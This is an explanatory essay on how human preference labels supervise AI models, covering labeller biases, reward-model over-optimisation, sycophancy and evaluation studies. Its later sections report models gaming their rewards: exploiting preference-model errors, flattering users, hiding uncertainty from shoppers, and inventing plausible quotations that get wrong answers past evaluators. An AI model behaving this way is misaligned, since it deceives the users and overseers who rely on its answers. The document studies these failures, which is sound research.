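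Labels on single answers also miss part of what makes an assistant helpful. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues distinguish helping with one query from consistently helping people with different needs. An assistant could write a tenant an excellent letter in English and a useless one in the tenant's first language, and a labeller who saw only the English letter would have no reason to mark the assistant down.

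Coyne suggests labelling each part of helpfulness separately. Tenants could judge the tone of a letter while housing lawyers checked the law. This would prevent a charming tone from hiding a legal error, as it can in a single overall label. It would also cost more, and someone would still have to weight the parts. Coyne replies that ordinary labels already contain an unstated weighting. He would ask whether designers, evidence or public authority should settle the weighting, as he would for any other question.

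### Can developers subtract the errors?

If labellers make mistakes in known ways, developers might be able to correct for them. Researchers have tried this when inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes someone who plans a route past a donut shop without foreseeing that she will want to stop once it is close. An observer who assumed that she always acts on her considered preferences might conclude that she had wanted a donut all along, but one who knew that people give too much weight to immediate rewards could avoid this mistake.

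The correction works only if the observer knows what sort of mistake she makes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that choices alone don't reveal this. It divides a person into a reward, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Any reward is compatible with any observed behaviour, because the planner could be one that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

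The same problem appears in preference models. Researchers often multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number $c$, which represents how consistently a labeller picks what she values more. Reversing the sign of $c$ and of both scores leaves every prediction unchanged. The labels therefore cannot distinguish a labeller who usually picks what she values more from one who has the opposite values and usually picks what she values less. The labels also cannot separate merit from bias. A score gap of 0.41 could be a real advantage of 1 partly hidden by a bias of 0.59 in the other direction, or a real disadvantage of 1 outweighed by a bias of 1.41.

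The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work either, at least if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. One of the simplest is that the person wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. The explanation with everything reversed is about as simple as the original. (Their claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than these is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments.)

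They conclude that developers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People constantly judge that others have acted against their own interests, and they often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions. But developers can't get them just by collecting more choices.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the same difficulty with much simpler biases. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. Suppose an option works half the time, but the user also mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. To her, it seems to work $0.5+0.4\times0.5=70\%$ of the time. She behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really works 70% of the time, so an observer can't tell the two apart, however many choices they watch.

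An observer who can intervene may do better. Suppose the user has confirmation bias, that is, she discounts failures when she already expects success. The observer can force an option to fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough forced failures let the observer tell the two types apart almost perfectly. The test doesn't work for every bias, because someone who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased user does. A developer would also need a good reason to give users bad results on purpose.

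Waiting for people to learn from their mistakes helps only partly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices become close to optimal over time. Her behaviour reveals which action she prefers in each situation but generally not how she ranks the others, and a preference model has to rank mediocre answers too.

In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating every bias as random inconsistency damaged inferences about people's preferences far more than the biases themselves did when the observer knew their type. Theoretical results differ on how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred preferences. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On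 the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases with arbitrarily bad effects, but they show that under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model. If those conditions hold for labellers, better psychology would gradually give developers better preference models.

Developers can also study labellers on questions with known answers. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people behave in cases where the reward is known, then using this to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. For questions about medicine doses, a developer could include some that pharmacists had already answered and measure the mistakes labellers made. Correcting for those mistakes would work on new questions only if labellers made similar mistakes there.

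Horter and colleagues tested a way to correct for labellers' biases when training language models. They used multiple-choice questions covering 29 cognitive biases and simulated labellers who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A second language model estimated how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and the researchers gave suspect choices less weight when training the preference model.

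| Simulated labels, biased to correct | Correct answers, standard training | Correct answers, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3:1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5:1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The starting model was right 42.4% of the time. With 3:1 labels, most of which favored the wrong answer, standard training produced an assistant that almost always gave that answer, while the corrected version did better than the starting model.

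The correction depended on a judge that could already recognise the biases. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the correction raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the improvement was at most one point. The judge was systematically wrong on some biases, so the researchers reversed its verdicts after checking 20 labelled examples of each type. Those few known answers showed whether to reverse the verdicts, which more preference labels could not have shown.

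This is good evidence that developers can correct shared errors they know how to detect, but it doesn't help much with errors that nobody has noticed. Since the judge identified the more biased answer in 82% of validation pairs, a developer might do just as well by using its verdicts as labels instead of the biased ones. The baselines in the main experiments used fixed or random weights, so they don't test this.

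Horter and colleagues also recognise a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. They defend overruling people only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. That is reasonable for the Linda problem, because probability theory settles which answer is right. It is harder to defend if labellers prefer a sympathetic reply about the broken heating to a list of steps. The model might classify their choice as an emotional bias, but the labellers made no mistake if the tenant wanted sympathy.

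## How well does a preference model supervise helpfulness?

Preference labels should work better for helpfulness than for most goals, because people who ask for help can often tell whether an answer gave them what they wanted. In early tests, people preferred assistants trained on these labels by a wide margin. But the judges were mostly the same kind of people who had supplied the labels, and an answer can please its reader without helping her much.

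### How much the labels added

InstructGPT's answers beat GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, but GPT-3 was a weak opponent because it had learned only to continue text. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a preface designed to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 to find a good preface, and the team used the preference model's scores to choose between their prefaces. InstructGPT still won 71% of the time.

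Comparing InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning is more informative about the labels. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's output about 73% of the time, so by their standard preference training added a lot to imitation.

The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks. Such collections favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This fits the argument for using labels when a goal is vague, since the tasks that were easy to grade left out most of what customers wanted. But the comparison isn't a clean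 test of preference labels, because the model trained only to imitate labellers' answers also did better than the FLAN and T0 models.

InstructGPT might have beaten GPT-3 by learning the preferences of the 40 or so people who trained it. To check, the researchers hired a second group of labellers who supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. Its members came from the same hiring companies but had not taken the screening test.

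In Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic, crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, whereas InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged answers to strangers' prompts. A crowdworker asked for help with any task that could be done in text, read two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The researchers selected workers mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations, not for agreeing with anyone's choices, because they assumed that people who write well also judge well.

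The helpfulness labels came in three batches. The first contained 44,000 comparisons of answers from an early assistant. The second contained 52,000 comparisons of answers, each of which a preference model had picked as the best of several, usually 16, before a crowdworker saw it. The third contained 22,000 comparisons of answers from assistants trained with RLHF. The researchers replaced these assistants with improved versions about once a week for five weeks.

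These updates gave the preference model examples of better answers than the first assistant could write. To test whether the updates helped, the researchers trained one assistant on the first batch alone and another on an equal mixture of all three, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. Preferences also became harder to predict as the answers improved. The preference model's accuracy on new pairs fell from 74% for the first batch to 70% for the second and 67% for the third.

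In another test, the researchers hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. Crowdworkers then compared the writers' final answers with answers from two models. They preferred the answers of the model trained to be helpful and harmless to the writers' about 57% of the time (56% in the detailed results), and those of the model trained only to be helpful 51% of the time.

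Bai and colleagues urge caution about this result. Many of the writers' questions were easy, and few resembled requests from someone with a practical need. Some of the writers' answers were also poor, including one about fracking that began "I don't know exactly how it works". The researchers expected a skilled human assistant, even one limited to chat without internet access, to be much more useful than their models.

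In all these tests, people from much the same workforce supplied the training labels and judged the results. The ratings from InstructGPT's second group of labellers show that the assistant had learned more than a few individuals' quirks, but they can't reveal a taste or misconception that both groups shared. None of the tests measured what happened after people used the answers.

### When the score keeps rising

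For ordinary answers, the helpfulness preference model's predictions closely matched crowdworkers' choices. They matched less closely when both answers had high scores, and training pushes the assistant towards such answers. This was partly because the preference model's training data contained few high-scoring answers and partly because good answers are harder to tell apart.

Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate preference model to each half. They trained an assistant against the first model and scored its answers with both. If the answers were getting better by the crowdworkers' standard, both scores should rise together. They did for about the first 150,000 answers scored during reinforcement learning. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second because the assistant had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model.

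This divergence between the two models' scores is an early sign of over-optimisation. It shows that the first model overstated how much the answers had improved, not that they had become worse. Larger preference models were more robust to over-optimisation. The test can miss over-optimisation because both models learned from the same workforce. If the crowdworkers liked confident answers, both models would reward confidence and their scores would still agree.

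When crowdworkers directly compared assistants from different stages of training, they also found less improvement than the preference model had predicted. Much of the difference arose because the preference model was scoring a somewhat different task from the one people were judging. During training, the assistant added one answer to a conversation that other models had written, while in the test it continued conversations that included its own earlier answers.

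Testing whether answers eventually get worse as they are optimised against a preference model takes far more judgments than researchers can afford to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a preference model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller preference models on 90,000 of these labels. As they optimised answers against the smaller models, the gold model's scores for those answers first rose and then fell.

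They optimised the answers in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold scores closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

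The starting model's average score is zero. With a larger $\alpha$, optimisation improves the answers faster, and with a larger $\beta$, the smaller model's errors offset these gains sooner. Both numbers depend on the preference model and its data, and they differ between the two methods. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping point, which is $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

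The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so we can work out an example. The table uses invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$.

| Answers generated ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers produces a result about as good as choosing from four, but takes much more computation. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-$n$ formula using real data up to $n=1{,}000$, then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

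Random errors in the scores can't fully explain the decline. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed, and quality has three times the variance of the noise. Choosing higher-scoring answers partly selects for noise that raised the score, so each extra point of score brings only 0.75 points of quality on average, but quality still rises. A decline must have another cause, such as the preference model rewarding a feature that stops being useful in large amounts. A longer letter to the landlord may be better because it includes the dates when the heating failed, but a preference model that has learned to reward length could give its highest score to a 12-page letter.

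Larger preference models and more labels raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models did little better than chance. A larger assistant model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Most of these experiments left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, in that the assistant moved less far but its answers were no better at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

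A developer still needs to know how far a given set of labels can take an assistant. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit:

$$\text{improvement} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that would suit a given prompt. The part with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and an assistant can do no better with the labels than pick the best of those. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, a bound that grows very slowly with $N$.

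If the labels cover 1,000 suitable answers, the limit stops rising once $K$ reaches about 6.9. Covering a million answers would take a thousand times as many labels and raise the maximum improvement by only 41%. This suggests that how far the assistant is allowed to move from its starting point should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues prove the same upper limit for noisy labels. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

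The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so it leaves out much of what lets a real preference model generalise. Experiments with a gold model are also limited, because they define the gold model's scores as correct and so measure only how far an assistant departs from its labeller's judgment. If real labellers reward the wrong thing, an assistant could become worse without any over-optimisation in this sense.

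Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's comparisons in place of the gold score. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

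### Who likes long answers and lists?

An assistant may write long answers full of bullet points because labellers wanted them, or because the preference model exaggerated a slight preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by changing an answer's length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy one at a time.

For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it. For example, one plain answer about exercise and blood pressure became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The model then rewrote the altered answer to remove the feature, so both answers in each pair had been rewritten. Three people compared each pair, and the researchers took the majority's choice. They also gave the same pairs to four open preference models and to three commercial language models acting as judges.

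The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. This is a poor result, since tossing a coin would produce disagreement half the time, but the pairs were made to bring out these biases. Preference models should do better on ordinary pairs, where one answer is often clearly more useful. Some of the disagreement must also come from noise in the human labels, because on a close pair, the majority of another three people could easily have chosen the other answer.

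The preference models mostly matched people in favouring lists. On the altered pairs, the models favoured lists 89.5% of the time, people favoured them about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one answer had a list, labellers had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. This preference is a bias only if lists don't help, and a tenant with four things to do about her heating may well find a numbered list easier to follow.

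Preference models favoured jargon and vagueness far more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. When only one of two answers in the training data contained jargon, labellers chose that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have liked those answers because experts who use technical terms also tend to know more. A preference model that treats technical terms as a sign of quality will reward them even when they add nothing.

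Averaged across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a preference model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, but it matters more that people slightly disfavored these features while the model favored them.

InstructGPT had a related problem. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that there was no way to predict accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. The instruction was sensible, but the assistant had apparently learned to hedge even when the answer was obvious.

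Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the preference models on extra pairs in which a good answer beat a worse one rewritten to include, say, more jargon. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the retraining discouraged lists and people liked them. Developers can use this method to remove a bias they have noticed, but they first need to ask people whether it is a bias.

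### Flattery that users enjoy

Suppose the tenant writes that she has decided to stop paying rent until the heating works. One answer praises her for standing up for herself and drafts a defiant letter. Another warns that she could be evicted and suggests reporting the fault to the local authority first. If she picks the first answer because it agrees with her, her label rewards sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them.

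In the experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic answer about half the time. The preference models chose it slightly less often, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Similar overall rates can hide a lot of disagreement about when agreeing with the user is appropriate. The language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time. This is a concern for developers who replace human labels with AI feedback, since AI judges may favor sycophantic answers more than people do.

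In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether human labels were a source of sycophancy. They first showed that five leading assistants of the time were sycophantic in several ways. For example, the assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user said she liked it, and they often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. The researchers then analysed labels from Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that agreement with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a labeller chose, even after accounting for other features.

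The same labels also rewarded truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels were probably one of several causes, along with the text and example answers the model had learned from earlier.

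In April 2025, OpenAI discovered how much users' approval could distort an assistant. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave its own account of the causes. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could worsen sycophancy in some cases.

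The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small number of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. Outsiders can't check how much each change contributed, because OpenAI did not publish the rewards or their weights.

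Hiring more representative labellers would not have prevented this failure, because the thumbs ratings came from the users themselves, many of whom wanted agreement. OpenAI's account also suggests that preference training doesn't have to increase sycophancy, since another reward had been limiting it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then tested how this affects people in two experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better,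 trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues found something similar with political topics, in three experiments with about 3,300 participants. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased.

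These studies measured attitudes and intentions soon after a conversation, so they don't show how many friendships or decisions suffer in the long run. Some users who felt sure they were right may have been right. But the ratings are a serious problem for preference training, because using them as labels would have favoured the version that made people less willing to apologise.

### Asking again after the advice has been used

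One remedy is to wait to ask for the label until the tenant has seen what the defiant letter led to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and that the assistant can influence this prediction. An assistant can then earn a high rating by making those consequences sound good.

In one experiment, simulated customers asked an assistant for shopping advice. Sometimes the assistant didn't know whether a product had a feature the customer needed. Training on immediate ratings taught it to hide this uncertainty or to claim that the product had the feature. Customers' satisfaction rose during training, but their purchases served them worse.

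The paper's alternative is hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer buying the product and discovering that the feature is missing. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the assistant. Assistants trained on these later ratings served customers' real needs much better. In a human study, participants who had learned how their purchases turned out were also more satisfied with these assistants.

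Shopping suits this method because a customer soon finds out whether a product has a feature. The tenant might have to judge her letter without knowing whether the landlord repaired the heating because of it or because another tenant complained. A simulation could show her a likely reply from the landlord, but the reply would be misleading if the model wrongly predicted that threats work. Hindsight also doesn't always correct flattery. Someone whose chatbot convinced her not to apologise to a friend may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship, and may still think a year later that the advice was good.

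How well preference labels supervise helpfulness depends on what a user needs to know to judge the answer. If she asks for a politer version of an email, she can judge most of what matters by reading it. Labels from people like her are then good evidence, as long as training doesn't push the assistant toward answers too different from the ones they compared. If she asks whether to withhold her rent, her approval mainly shows that the answer appealed to her, so the developer needs another way to find out whether it was good advice.

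## Can preference labels teach a model to be accurate?

Labellers often can't tell whether an answer is true just by reading it. Even so, early assistants trained on preference labels gave fewer false answers than the models they started from.

### Early gains in truthfulness

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions. The gain was just as strong on the questions that were not chosen to trip up GPT-3. On customers' tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%.

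Both comparisons include the effect of the demonstrations that InstructGPT learned to imitate before its preference training. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned their assistants without such demonstrations, so their test better isolates the effect of preference training. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, preference training raised the scores of their larger models, and the gain grew with model size.

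Preference labels could make a model more accurate in several ways. A labeller can spot an invented detail in a summary because she has the original document, and she may happen to know that a popular belief is false. The preference model also starts as a copy of a language model that has learned from far more text than any labeller has read. If it learns from the errors labellers catch to give low scores to false statements, it may also give low scores to falsehoods that no labeller would have caught. But it might instead learn to give low scores to statements that sound false to a labeller. Both lessons fit the labels equally well wherever labellers are right, and the TruthfulQA results don't show which one the models learned.

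The gains had limits. On a set of general language tests, Bai and colleagues' larger assistants beat the models they were trained from on everything except TriviaQA, a trivia test. We should expect roughly this result if labels mostly make a model more likely to use what it has already learned, since a choice between two answers contains very few new facts. InstructGPT still made up facts and sometimes failed to detect false premises in questions.

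### How many labellers have to notice an error?

Suppose one answer gives the right dose of a painkiller in plain words, and another gives the wrong dose with more confidence. Labellers who notice the error choose the plain answer. The rest go by style, and 70% of them choose the confident one. If a share $d$ of labellers notices the error, the share of labels that favour the true answer is

$$d + 0.3(1-d)$$

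The table shows the result of training on these labels with a weak penalty ($\beta=0.1$), starting from an assistant that gives each answer half the time.

| Labellers who notice the error | Labels favouring the true answer | Trained assistant gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 44% | 8% |
| 30% | 51% | 60% |
| 50% | 65% | 99.8% |

Attentive labellers can teach the assistant the right dose even as a minority, as long as they make up more than about 29% of all labellers. With a smaller share, training makes the assistant less accurate than it was before. The 70% figure is invented, but the example shows how labels can improve accuracy on some questions and reduce it on others within the same project.

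A labeller may miss an error because she has too little time to check or doesn't know enough to recognise it. She may also never look for it, because the developer asked her which answer was better rather than which was true. More pay per label would help with the lack of time but do little about the other two problems, so it matters which explanation fits the evidence.

### What overall ratings reward

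Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred answers with dead web links. The question they were asked explains this better than a lack of time or knowledge, since clicking a link takes seconds and no expertise. The question combined helpfulness and honesty in a single choice, so a labeller could reward an answer for looking well sourced without checking whether the sources existed.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how much truth counts in overall ratings. They collected 900 answers, written by four language models or taken from human-written references, to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers checked each answer for ten types of error:

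- harmful content;
- bad grammar or spelling;
- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't;
- repetition;
- refusing a reasonable request;
- ignoring instructions about format or length;
- irrelevance;
- factual errors;
- misrepresenting information in the prompt;
- self-contradiction.

A different group rated the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors, so each error's weight estimates how much it lowers the score. Refusing to answer had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt also lowered scores, but much less.

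The raters may have cared more about truth than the low weight suggests. Some of them probably never noticed the errors. The error labels were also unreliable, and measuring a factor unreliably makes it look less important in a regression than it is. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues had included answers to a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although an answer about the wrong topic is no more likely to be false. Their poor first impression of an answer seems to have affected how they judged the rest of it.

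The wording of the task mattered too. Crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave overall scores, and these scores followed the errors they found more closely than did the scores of people who rated quality alone. Some of this difference is expected, because the same person made both judgments. But it also suggests that people penalise errors more when asked to look for them.

### Confident answers and missed errors

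In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the answers. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers again checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
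|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers reported the fewest. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. If these ratios were the shares of labellers who notice an error, the share for cautious answers would be above the 29% tipping point in the painkiller example, and the share for assertive answers would be below it. The ratios are only a rough guide to those shares, because crowdworkers may have flagged some true statements.

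The researchers' figures are also rough. The 300 answers were spread over five kinds of instruction, so each figure comes from about 60 answers, and the people who checked them were hoping for a particular result. Some of the differences between the rows are probably real but unrelated to tone. For example, cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Limited time seems the likeliest reason crowdworkers missed these errors. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error. Because they were paid by the pair, anyone who stopped to look things up earned less per hour. The question they were asked can't explain the missed errors, because the instructions told them to look for factual errors and to use Wikipedia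 or Google. Lack of expertise is a weak explanation, since most of the topics were everyday ones.

Measuring agreement between crowdworkers would not have revealed the problem, because people who all overlook the same mistake also agree. In the first experiment, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

More assertive answers also received higher overall ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, because the models also differed in other ways.

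### Training answers to convince

If people accept confident falsehoods, an assistant trained on their approval might learn to produce more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every one of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average. The researchers trained the models against three rewards:

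- for reading, a preference model trained on Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two chatbot answers;
- also for reading, a preference model trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions;
- for programming, an automatic check that a program passes the two easiest tests.

The check substituted for human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its results correlated with people's judgments almost as well as one person's judgments correlated with another's.

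After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged whether answers were correct, not whether they liked them, and earned more money for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

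| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the second row, evaluators would have done better after training by tossing a coin.

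The evaluators tried as hard after RLHF as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But wrong answers became harder to catch. Before RLHF, the model might begin an argument for a wrong answer by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, it defended one option throughout, picked out passages that seemed to support it, and invented more plausible quotations and statistics. The trained model's faulty programs were less readable, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One such program passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. A clearer program from the original model passed 58% of the full set but failed its evaluator's first test.

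Lack of time explains the evaluators' errors on the reading task better than lack of knowledge does. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, so ordinary readers can find them. Reading a passage of this length takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, but the evaluators had only about three. In the programming task, skill may also have mattered, because a more experienced programmer might have written harder tests in the same ten minutes.

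Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy then improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading answers.

### What the preference model could see

The flaws in the rewards were larger than the paper suggests. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the preference models in the reading task were given only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, cut off at 482 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as not containing enough information to answer the questions.

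A policy in this position can do little more than guess, and a preference model that was never given the passage can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Its score rose while its accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment, where accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

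They then gave the policy and the preference model the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the score rose. So access to the whole passage produced most of the gain, while the change of model or prompt was enough to stop the decline.

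The original researchers replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators can't read a long source for every answer. They also cited earlier experiments in which human judges had not seen the full passage. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentions the cuts.

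The criticism greatly weakens the claim that standard RLHF produced the misleading answers. Most developers would not knowingly train an assistant to answer questions about a document that neither it nor its preference model could read. The reading experiment is better evidence of what happens when a reward contains no information about the truth but is still higher for persuasive answers. That is a realistic worry when labellers compare answers about a drug interaction and can't look up the facts.

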